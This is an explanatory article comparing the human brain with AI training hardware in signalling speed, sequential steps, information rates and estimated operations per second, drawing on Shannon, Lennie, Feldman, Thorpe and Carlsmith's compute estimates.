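# Comparing Brains with AI Hardware: Speed, Input and the Amount of Text Each Can Learn From

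## What is being compared, and in which units

Comparing the human brain with AI hardware means comparing a person with the machines that train large neural networks, in speed, in the information they take in and in how much they learn from it. The difference is clearest in reading. An adult reads about four words a second, while a pod, a block of several thousand chips that together train one network, processes millions of tokens a second. A token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word.

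Before language models existed, the AI forecasters Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil tried to predict when computer hardware would be "equivalent" to a brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, recalls the objection that hardware does nothing without software, and that the right software may be very hard to create. In neural networks, this software comes from training rather than being written line by line, and training requires data as well as computation. A comparison therefore has to cover how much data brains and AI systems learn from as well as how fast they run. The units for these quantities come from neuroscience, computer engineering and information theory, which developed them for different purposes.

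### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and one long fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's own signal away. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain a voltage across it. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in, and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the connections with other neurons. There it triggers the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of that change depends on the strength of the synapse, which changes with experience.

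This textbook account omits other processes that may contribute to what the brain computes. Carlsmith's full study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, lists chemicals that spread more widely through the tissue, direct electrical junctions between cells, and signals from the brain's non-neuronal cells.

The usual count of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains, in which researchers counted cell nuclei that carried a protein typical of neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asked how much can be concluded from four brains. The counts ranged from about 79 to 95 billion, and because there were only four, the 95% confidence interval for the average is wide, from 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same method on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Age, sex, brain size and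 undetected errors in the method could each contribute to the difference, but Goriely finds no clear explanation. Lent (2025), whose group produced the lower count, defends the familiar number in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* and stresses how difficult post-mortem work on human brains is, but also recommends using the number with caution.

This dispute matters little for a comparison with machines, because 61 and 99 billion neurons differ by a factor of only 1.6. The number of synapses is less certain. Open Philanthropy's study gives an average of 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron and a total of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ (100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). That total spans one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten; two orders of magnitude are a factor of a hundred, and six are a factor of a million. Many quantities in this field are similarly uncertain, so a gap between brain and machine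 is meaningful only if it is much wider than the uncertainty on both sides.

The evidence for the synapse range is thin. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* leans towards the low end, and traces one widely repeated range to a website that gave no source for it. The firmest count covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, for which BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex* lists 1.5 × 10¹⁴. AI Impacts cites textbook estimates, gathered by the neuroscientist Eric Chudler, that place only 10 to 30% of the brain's neurons in the cortex. A whole-brain total therefore depends on what one assumes about the other neurons.

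The brain uses about 20 watts for everything from perception to movement, according to *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026).

### Accelerators, tokens and parameters

An accelerator is a chip designed for matrix arithmetic, which makes up nearly all of a neural network's computation. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training a large model takes many chips. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI used more than 10,000 GPUs for GPT-3, its 2020 language model.

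With that many chips, the wiring between them becomes part of the computer, and in a pod it is dense enough for thousands of accelerators to work on one network. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes a training pod of 9,600 chips that share two petabytes of fast memory (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes). Google Cloud describes the layout as a 3D torus, a three-dimensional grid whose opposite faces connect. In August 2026 Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed this model as "coming soon". The pod generally available then had 9,216 chips.

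The network consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that people often compare to the strengths of synapses. To train a language model, software first splits the text into tokens, which are usually whole common words or pieces of rarer ones. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so 100 words come to roughly 133 tokens. The ratio varies with the software, and many other languages need more tokens per word. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the list through layers of multiplications with its parameters, and produces a probability for every possible next token.

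The training program then calculates, for each parameter, which small change would have made the actual next token more probable. It averages these changes over a batch of examples and adjusts all the parameters at once, which counts as one parameter update. In a large run, a single batch can hold millions of tokens, and the chips have to exchange their results before the next batch begins.

All the data that passes through the model in this way is its training corpus. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its model V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Each token therefore uses only 49 billion parameters, called the active parameters.

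### Bits, and how many of them English contains

A bit is the amount of information needed to decide between two equally likely options. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) explains it with the game Twenty Questions. A well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the remaining possibilities, which yields one bit. Twenty such questions can identify one item among 2²⁰, or about a million.

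When the options are not equally likely, the information in an outcome depends on how surprising it is. An outcome of probability p carries −log₂ p bits. In the letter frequencies that Stony Brook University's *The Mathematics of Communication* reproduces, E makes up 12.7% of English text and Z 0.1%, so an E carries about 3 bits and a Z about 10. Entropy is the average of this surprise, with each outcome weighted by how often it occurs:

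H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₘ log₂ pₘ)

If all twenty-six letters were equally likely, each would have an entropy of 4.7 bits. Real English has much less, because some letters are more common than others and each letter depends on those before it. Shannon measured the difference in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Letter frequencies alone lower the figure to 4.14 bits. Taking the previous letter into account lowers it to 3.56, and taking the previous two into account lowers it to about 3.3. Tables of longer combinations did not exist, so Shannon turned to people, who know a great deal about their language without having tabulated it.

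In Shannon's experiment, a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, trying each letter until they got it right, and Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took. In one passage of 102 characters, the person got 79 right on the first guess. The list of guess counts is therefore mostly ones, which makes it highly predictable. It still contains all the information in the passage, because an exact copy of the guesser, given only the counts, would make the same guesses in the same order and could rebuild the text. So the entropy of the text cannot be higher than the entropy of the counts. A second formula, applied to the same data, gives a lower bound. When the guesser knew the preceding 100 letters, the upper bound was 1.3 bits per letter and the lower bound was 0.6, which is usually summarized as about 1 bit per character.

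That number is rough. It comes from a hundred guesses at that length of context, all in one biography of Thomas Jefferson, and Shannon noted that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry are generally harder to predict. The proof of the lower bound also assumes a perfect guesser, though Shannon's rough calculations suggested that the bound still held for imperfect human guessers. An uncertainty of a factor of two matters little for comparisons that span many orders of magnitude.

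The difference between information and storage matters. A plain text file uses one byte, or 8 bits, for each character of English. At Shannon's average of 4.5 letters a word, plus a space, a novel of 100,000 words has 550,000 characters. It takes up 4.4 million bits on a disk but contains only about 550,000 bits of information, or about one bit per character. Comparing a file size with a measurement of human information intake therefore introduces an error of about a factor of eight.

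The figure of one bit per character applies to a reader who already knows English. The same page would hold several times as much information for a reader who knew only the alphabet. Each parameter update in language-model training is meant to lower this same quantity, measured as the model's average surprisal at the next token.

### Counting the arithmetic of training

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures its rate. Manufacturers drop the "per second", so Google's "121 ExaFlops" for its new pod means 121 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The precision of the numbers also matters. According to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*, the 121 exaflops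 refer to 4-bit numbers, each of which can take only sixteen values, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers.

A simple rule gives the total for a training run:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and tracing the error back through the network to find how the parameter should change takes two of each.

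For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the rule gives 6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion, or about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters by mistake would inflate the result more than thirtyfold. The rule is approximate because it omits some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. The total also excludes the further training DeepSeek did after the main run. By the same rule, each training token takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so hardware that sustained one exaFLOP/s would process more than three million tokens a second, which is why a pod's reading speed runs into the millions.

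### Four quantities that people run together

Much of the confusion in brain–machine comparisons comes from treating the following measures as versions of one thing called speed or power.

| Quantity | Unit | In a machine | In a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | cycles per second (hertz) | the ticks by which a chip times its steps | no single clock; people usually substitute the rate at which neurons spike |
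| Arithmetic rate | FLOP/s | operations the chips carry out | an estimate of the arithmetic that would reproduce what the brain does |
| Information rate | bits per second | data that moves between memory, chips and network | signals from the senses, or the choices that behaviour reveals |
| Total data learned from | tokens, words or bits | the training corpus | everything a person has read, heard and otherwise sensed |

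Clock frequency is a poor guide to how much arithmetic a chip can do. Google's 121 exaflops, divided among 9,600 chips, is about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for each chip. No chip runs at more than a few billion clock cycles per second, so each chip must perform millions of operations per cycle. It does this with a vast number of small arithmetic units working in parallel.

A training run's FLOP count also does not determine how much data the run used. By the rule above, the compute that trained V4-Pro could instead have trained a model with ten times the active parameters on a tenth of the text.

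A figure in bits per second should state where it was measured. In the same person, the flow of signals leaving the eye is vastly larger than the flow of information in speech, and both figures are valid answers to different questions. A rate must also be multiplied by time to give a total. A pod can train around the clock for weeks, while a person reads for a small part of each day over decades, so the ratio of their reading speeds differs from the ratio of the amounts they have read.

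## Clock speed, signal delays and steps in sequence

People usually compare a chip's clock frequency with the spike rate of neurons, which ranges from one spike every few seconds for the average neuron to a thousand a second for the fastest.

### How fast neurons signal

After each millisecond-long spike, the neuron's channels need time to reset. At first the neuron cannot spike again, and then it briefly needs a stronger input than usual. This refractory period limits the neuron to about 1,000 spikes a second, the figure the neurobiologist Liqun Luo gives in Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018). Cortical neurons rarely come close to this rate. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) cites recordings from monkeys in which neurons engaged in a task briefly reached up to 100 spikes a second. For cells in the auditory cortex, *The cortical energy needed for conscious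 perception* gives a baseline of about 25 spikes a second and a peak of at least 150.

Signals also take time to travel. Luo estimates that the fastest chemical synapse takes about one millisecond to transmit a signal, though direct electrical junctions between cells and events within a single dendrite can be faster. Textbook speeds along axons range from less than a metre a second in the thinnest fibres to about 100 metres a second in the thickest, which have a fatty insulating layer. A signal therefore takes about 1 millisecond to travel ten centimetres along a fast axon, but 100 milliseconds along one that conducts at a metre a second. Most local wiring in the cortex is thin, with an average diameter of 0.3 micrometres in Lennie's figures.

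The average firing rate is harder to establish than the peak, because an electrode records only the few cells near it. Lennie therefore estimated it from the energy supply. Cells run on a molecule called ATP, and measurements of sugar consumption imply that the human cortex uses 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. About half of that powers the pumps in cell membranes. Most of the pumping only maintains the resting voltage of neurons and their supporting cells, which leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute for spikes. Each spike costs the pumps some 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules, largely because it reaches about 17,500 synapses and sets off currents in the receiving cells. AI Impacts writes out the division, with 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons in the cortex:

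3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ (60 × 2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second per neuron

Lennie's original figures give an average of one spike per neuron every six seconds. When Lennie replaced the inputs to the calculation with extreme values that all reduce the energy each spike needs, the average rose only to 0.94 spikes a second. On the original figures, an average of 1.8 spikes a second would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

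Direct recordings give higher averages. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* lists rates from 0.15 to 16 spikes a second, with means between 1.5 and 4. Zheng and Meister also give "a few spikes per second" for the mammalian cortex, citing Lennie, whose best estimate is more than ten times lower. Part of the difference is probably because electrodes detect large, active cells more easily than silent ones. Species also matters, since Lennie calculates that a spike in human cortex uses 3.3 times as much energy as one in a rat's. One spike a second is a reasonable round number for people, though the true average could be several times higher or lower.

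Few neurons fire at the average rate at any given moment. If a strong signal means ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, Lennie's estimate of the cortex's energy budget allows only one cortical neuron in 312 to send such a signal at any moment, even if all the others are silent.

A neuron that fires at a low rate can still time its spikes precisely. Nachev (2016), in *Why Our ‘Procrastinating’ Brains Still Outperform Computers*, notes that even a fly's neurons respond to outside events with a precision of a few milliseconds. If a neuron spikes once in a second and the timing is accurate to 4 milliseconds, the spike marks one of 250 distinguishable moments, which could in principle carry about 8 bits. Zheng and Meister report a measured value of about 2 bits per spike across many species and firing rates. Counting spikes per second therefore misses some of the information neurons transmit.

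### What a chip's clock does

A chip's clock is a regular electrical signal. Between ticks, signals run through small blocks of logic circuits. At each tick, storage cells capture the results and pass them to the next blocks, so the time between ticks has to be long enough for the slowest block to finish. In the part of an accelerator that multiplies matrices, each tick typically moves numbers one place along a grid of arithmetic units, and each unit does a multiplication and an addition.

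A state-of-the-art GPU has a clock frequency of around 1 gigahertz, or a billion cycles a second, according to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a short online post. One cycle lasts a nanosecond, in which light travels 30 centimetres. The post argues that no useful computation finishes that quickly. On the A100, a GPU that NVIDIA introduced in 2020, it takes about 30 cycles to read or write a value in the L1 cache, the small memory closest to the arithmetic units. Reading or writing a value in the larger L2 cache takes 200 to 350 cycles. Starting each new operation in software adds more delay.

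These memory delays are a better match for a synapse than a single clock cycle, because a synapse stores its own strength. When a signal crosses it, the brain in effect looks up a stored number and applies it in one event, which takes about a millisecond. At 1 gigahertz, a cache read takes 30 to 350 nanoseconds, so the chip is roughly 3,000 to 30,000 times as fast.

### The factor of ten million

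Luo traces the comparison of brains and computers to *The Computer and the Brain*, a 1958 book by the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann defined a neuron's reaction time as the interval before it could respond normally to a new stimulus, and put it at about 15 milliseconds. The vacuum tubes and transistors of the time took between 0.1 and 1 microsecond, so they were about 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast, but they were also far bulkier and used far more energy. Von Neumann therefore expected large brains to do many things at once and large computers to do things mostly one after another. He also cautioned that some calculations cannot run in parallel because each step needs the result of the one before, which is still true.

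The best-known modern version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Bostrom takes a peak rate of 200 spikes a second for neurons and 2 gigahertz for a microprocessor:

2,000,000,000 ÷ 200 = 10,000,000, or 10⁷

*Superintelligence 5*, an online guide to Bostrom's book, also gives his estimate that communication is about two million times faster between digital components than between neurons. Dividing the speed of light by two million gives 150 metres a second, a little above the textbook speed of the fastest axons. The ratio would be larger for the cortex's thin local fibres, which conduct signals more slowly.

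Luo also arrives at ten million, but from different numbers: 10 billion additions a second for a personal computer and 1,000 basic operations a second for a neuron. Both are five times Bostrom's figures, so the ratios agree by coincidence. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book on AI risk, compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire at most a hundred times a second. The neural figure is too low for a maximum. However, the same passage supposes that a thousand transistor operations might be needed to do the work of one neural operation, an allowance the simple ratio doesn't include. At a billion switches a second, that would reduce the advantage to a factor of ten thousand.

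| Brain | Machine | Machine faster by |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron's recovery time, about 15 milliseconds (von Neumann) | Tube or transistor, 0.1 to 1 microsecond | 10⁴ to 10⁵ |
| Peak of 200 spikes a second (Bostrom) | 2 gigahertz clock | 10⁷ |
| Maximum of 1,000 operations a second (Luo) | 10 billion additions a second | 10⁷ |
| Average of about 1 spike a second | 1 gigahertz clock | 10⁹ |
| Synaptic delay of 1 millisecond | Cache read, 30 to 350 nanoseconds | 3 × 10³ to 3 × 10⁴ |

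Each row compares components, and the results differ by a factor of more than 100,000. None of them gives the speed at which a whole task gets done. For that, one also needs the number of steps that have to happen in sequence:

speed-up on a task = (time per brain step × brain steps in sequence) ÷ (time per machine step × machine steps in sequence)

If the machine step is a clock cycle, the machine has the full ten-million-fold speed advantage only when it needs no more cycles in sequence than the brain needs neural steps. For some tasks the advantage is even larger. A computer adds two numbers in about one cycle, while a person takes about a second and uses a great many neurons. For others the advantage is much smaller. Nachev cites automated trading machines that make complex decisions in a thousandth of a second, about 200 times faster than the human minimum of about a fifth of a second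 for a choice.

### The hundred-step argument

Reaction times limit how many steps the brain can take in sequence. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made this argument in the early 1980s, and *Computing with structured connectionist networks* gives the derivation. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. Neurons take a few milliseconds for each basic operation. If each operation takes 5 milliseconds, the brain has time for about a hundred steps in sequence between seeing a picture and naming it.

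Many theories of the time described thought as a program that manipulates symbols under central control, one instruction after another. Such a program can do very little in a hundred instructions. In *Computational Constraints from Biology*, Feldman (1984) expressed "profound reservation" about these theories and added that there was no obvious way to translate them into neurons. The alternative was a network of many simple units working in parallel, and today's neural networks descend from that approach.

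The argument limits only the number of steps in sequence. Billions of neurons can take part in each step, so a hundred steps can contain an enormous amount of work. The argument also applies only to quick responses, because a person who spends an hour on a proof has time for 720,000 steps of 5 milliseconds. Its weak point is the definition of a step. Electrical junctions and events within dendrites can be faster than a chemical synapse, and with steps of one millisecond the limit for naming a picture would be 500 steps. That limit would still exclude a program that needs a million instructions in sequence.

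### Recognising an animal in 150 milliseconds

The half-second for naming a picture includes the time to choose a word and start speaking. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, tried to measure the visual part alone. Participants saw photographs that were new to them for 20 milliseconds each, and had to respond only if the photograph contained an animal. On average they were right 94% of the time, according to *Rapid gist perception of meaningful real-life scenes*.

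The researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity during the task with electrodes on the scalp. Averaged over many trials, the recordings for photographs with and without an animal began to differ about 150 milliseconds after the photograph appeared. The voltage over the front of the head became more negative when there was no animal. The researchers concluded that the brain can finish the visual processing for this task in under 150 milliseconds.

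The response itself comes later. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2000), in *Fast processing of natural scenes*, report average reaction times of 400 to 450 milliseconds. The quickest reliable responses are a better guide to the minimum. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* describes how researchers find them by dividing the reaction times into 10-millisecond intervals and looking for the first in which correct responses clearly outnumber errors. That interval comes at about 260 milliseconds when people respond by hand, and at 120 milliseconds when they respond by moving their eyes towards the animal. The time for eye movements is well below the 200 milliseconds that Nachev gives as the minimum for any choice.

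Practice does not seem to shorten the visual processing. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues later trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks (*A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, 2001). Afterwards, the participants categorised new scenes as fast as the familiar ones.

*The power of the feed-forward sweep* points out that the signal at 150 milliseconds could come from simple differences between photographs of animals and other photographs, such as colour or texture, rather than from recognition. Johnson and Olshausen (2003) add that the signal starts at the same time whether the person responds early or late, which is odd if the response depends on it. Researchers can remove the effect of the pictures by using the same ones as targets in one block of trials and as non-targets in another. Experiments with this control still found a signal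 related to the target, which began as early as 150 milliseconds on the fastest trials and later on slower ones. So 150 milliseconds is best taken as the time for a quick recognition rather than a typical one.

At 5 to 10 milliseconds per stage, 15 to 30 stages fit in 150 milliseconds. Even a neuron that fires 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds between spikes, so it can contribute only about one spike per stage. That is too few for a single neuron to convey a precise value through its firing rate, but large numbers of neurons can make up for this. Luo estimates that one neuron's signal is accurate to about 1 part in 100 at best. Averaging reduces independent errors by a factor equal to the square root of the number of signals, so a neuron that pools 100 such inputs can reach 1 part in 1,000 without waiting any longer.

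### How many steps a language model takes

A language model also has a limited number of steps for each token. GPT-3 had 96 layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. Most of the arithmetic inside a layer runs in parallel, although several matrix multiplications must run in sequence. The number of layers is close to Feldman's limit on the number of neural steps for naming a picture.

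A model can process all the tokens of a question together, layer by layer, so a longer question adds few steps in sequence. When it answers, it has to finish each token before starting the next. A 1,000-token answer from a model with 96 layers therefore takes 96,000 steps in sequence, and writing a long chain of reasoning first adds many more.

A thousand tokens are about 750 words. Zheng and Meister give 160 words a minute as the recommended rate for a spoken presentation. At that rate, a person would need about 280 seconds to say 750 words, enough time for about 56,000 neural steps of 5 milliseconds each. A person and the model therefore go through roughly similar numbers of sequential steps to produce the same amount of text. The similarity is loose because a layer of GPT-3 holds nearly two billion parameters, and nobody knows how much of its work corresponds to one step in a brain. But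 it suggests that a fair comparison of speed is between a neuron's few milliseconds and the time a chip needs for a whole layer.

### Writing speed against speech

A model that writes 100 tokens, or 75 words, a second is 28 times as fast as a person speaking at 160 words a minute (2.7 words a second). The speaker would have to talk for four weeks without a break to match a day of the model's output. This is a large advantage, but more than five orders of magnitude smaller than ten million.

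| Tokens per second, for one text | Words per second | Multiple of speaking speed | Cycles per token at 1 gigahertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 | 14 | 20 million |
| 100 | 75 | 28 | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 750 | 280 | 1 million |

The last column shows how the chip loses most of its clock-speed advantage. At 100 tokens a second, the chip uses ten million cycles per token. Each of the model's 96 layers therefore takes about 100,000 cycles, or a tenth of a millisecond, which is about 50 times as fast as a neural step of 5 milliseconds. The model also needs somewhat more steps than the speaker for the same text, which reduces the advantage from 50 to 28.

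To write ten million times as fast as a person speaks, a model would have to produce about 36 million tokens a second in a single text. At 1 gigahertz, that leaves 28 cycles for each token, fewer than the A100 needs to read once from its nearest cache.

Most of the cycles go to moving parameters and intermediate results, so hardware that moves them faster can raise the output speed. Software can also help by having a small model propose several tokens ahead for the large model to check together, so less of the work has to happen in sequence. Generating many texts at once raises a system's total output far more, but does not make any one of them finish sooner.

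### Brain rhythms and the speed of muscles

Faster neurons would presumably have been useful to many animals, and one proposed explanation for why evolution did not produce them involves the body. Jiang (2026) presents this explanation in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* as part of an argument that brain implants with more electrodes may not make people think or communicate much faster.

The evidence comes from brain rhythms, regular fluctuations in the combined activity of many neurons. The alpha rhythm, for example, has about ten cycles a second. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet the alpha rhythm and others have similar frequencies and shapes in all of them. This is surprising because a brain with 5,000 times the volume is about 17 times as long, so signals travelling at the same speed would take 17 times as long to cross it. The neuroscientists György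 Buzsáki, Nikos Logothetis and Wolf Singer suggest that a small number of thick, fast axons make up for the extra distance.

Those axons would explain how large brains keep the same timing, and Buzsáki argues that they need to because of how muscles work. The proteins that make muscles contract, actin and myosin, have much the same properties in all mammals, so commands from the brain have to reach the muscles within similar windows of time, whatever the size of the animal. The brain's rhythms may have stayed the same for this reason.

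Comparisons between mammals cannot confirm this, because mammals share much of their neural machinery as well as their muscle proteins. The rhythms could have stayed the same because ion channels and synapses did. The energy that spikes use could also explain a slow pace, and it has nothing to do with movement. The proposal is weakest for silent thought, which moves no muscles. Jiang argues that a brain that evolved with a body would have to be organised differently in time to form intentions much faster. But Jiang grants that the measurements, which all come from people's outward behaviour, leave room for a faster internal stream of plans or meanings.

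## Operations per second: estimates for the brain and figures for a pod

Neurons are slow, but billions of them work at once, so we can't infer the brain's total computation from the speed of one neuron. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is still the most detailed attempt to express that total in FLOP/s. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, for any cognitive task a human brain can do, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week.

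Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when only one other bridge exists. If the old bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough, though a better design might need fewer. If it is made of steel, no single number of bricks is "equivalent" to it. His estimates are therefore amounts of computing power that would probably be enough. He also assumes that the computer has all the memory and wiring it needs.

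### Counting synaptic events

Whatever happens inside a neuron can affect the rest of the brain only through the signals the neuron sends. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore ignore a great deal of the cell's chemistry. The simplest budget counts the spikes that arrive at synapses:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per arriving spike

Low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³

High end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷

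The low end allows one FLOP per event because a spike either arrives or does not, and when it arrives, the model does a single addition, adding the strength of the synapse to the receiving cell's voltage. The high end allows 100 FLOP to cover details that this addition leaves out. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, for example, allows 40 FLOP for the way the current at a synapse rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith rounds up to 100 to cover other omissions as well.

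The firing rates come mainly from Lennie's energy calculation. Many older estimates assumed far higher rates. In 1998, for example, Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10¹⁷ operations a second. With one signal a second, the same calculation gives about 10¹⁵.

A model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. In an "integrate-and-fire" model, the voltage rises with each input, leaks away over time and triggers a spike when it reaches a threshold. This takes 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond, or at most 13,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the opening and closing of ion channels, takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s. Carlsmith estimates between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10¹¹ neurons again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Neurons need as much computation as synapses here, although there are at least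 a thousand times fewer of them, because the model updates each neuron many times a second and does nothing at a synapse until a spike arrives.

That saving is an assumption. Some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, even when nothing happens there. With one-millisecond steps, this takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, each requiring at least one FLOP.

Carlsmith expects the same range to cover learning and the brain's other forms of signalling. Many of the changes involved in learning are slow, and chemicals that spread through the tissue act more slowly and less precisely than synapses. Some of the experts disagreed, and he treats how much computation learning requires as a significant uncertainty.

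### Scaling up from vision

Another approach starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The retina, the sheet of neural tissue at the back of the eye, suits this because researchers can control the light that enters it and record the spikes that leave it. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 10⁹ calculations a second. The brain exceeds the retina by a factor of 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. This gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the whole brain. Moravec's 1988 figure was 10¹⁴.

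The retina does more than Moravec assumed. For instance, it anticipates motion and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict its output spikes might need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's estimate. Scaling up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith gives these figures little weight, since the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

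For the visual cortex, Carlsmith uses EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories at a cost of about 10⁹ FLOP each. People can recognise about ten images a second, so a network that kept up with them would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The rest of the calculation depends on two guesses. One is how much of the brain does comparable work, and his middle guess is 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's neurons. The other is how much more computation a network would need to classify images as well as people do, since such networks fail on images that people find easy. Here his middle guess is a factor of 100:

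10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁵

10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ 0.0001 = 10¹⁶

Other guesses range from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up", so this range's overlap with the synaptic count only weakly supports that count.

### Limits from energy and communication

Physics sets a minimum cost for one kind of operation. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information releases a certain amount of heat, which at body temperature is at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain's 20 watts could therefore pay for this many erasures:

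20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ per second

An ordinary FLOP erases several bits. If it erases eight, the limit is about 10²¹ FLOP/s, and if it erases as many as the multiplier circuits in today's chips do, the limit is about 10¹⁹. A computer might need more than this to match the brain, because the brain may not do anything that resembles a FLOP, and in theory a computation can be arranged so that it erases very few bits. Several of the experts were still confident that the requirement is well below the limit.

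Noise suggests a tighter limit. The current at a synapse consists of individual charged atoms, and a random count of N atoms typically varies by about √N. To distinguish 256 levels, which is 8 bits of precision, a synapse would therefore need about 256², or 65,000, charges. Moving that many through a tenth of a volt takes about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. That comes to one watt at 10¹⁵ events a second and 100 watts at 10¹⁷, which is five times what the whole brain uses. With 5 bits of precision, the energy per event falls by a factor of 64, and 10¹⁷ events a second would take only about 1.6 watts. The calculation therefore rules out only a brain that is both very fast and very precise.

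The last approach is based on communication. AI Impacts counted each spike that crosses a synapse as one step along a link in a network, because engineers also measure supercomputers in steps per second. It estimated that the brain takes 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ of these steps per second. The supercomputers it examined did 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every step per second, and the same ratio in a brain would mean 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought that the brain's communication looked no better than that of a V100, a GPU with about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. These results differ by a factor of at least 100, and there is no clear reason why brains and supercomputers should have the same ratio of computation to communication.

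Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. Both probabilities are personal judgements. He finds the arguments for a figure below his main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ stronger than the arguments for one above it, for example because neurons are noisy and partly redundant, and because evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates more than the field as a whole does.

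### Estimates before and since

Most earlier estimates come from multiplying the same quantities. The results range from 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second, mainly because the assumed synapse counts and firing rates differ. Agreement among these estimates is weak evidence, because if counting spikes is the wrong approach, they are all wrong.

The estimates that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2008 have a much wider range because they cover whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's internal workings in software, at several levels of detail. Carlsmith reports that they range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for the random behaviour of single molecules, with 10¹⁸ for individual spiking neurons and 10²⁵ for the cells' metabolism. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, most people expected that emulation would need a level of detail between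 spiking neurons and metabolism. There is no obvious reason to model the brain in that much detail if the goal is only a machine that can do the brain's tasks.

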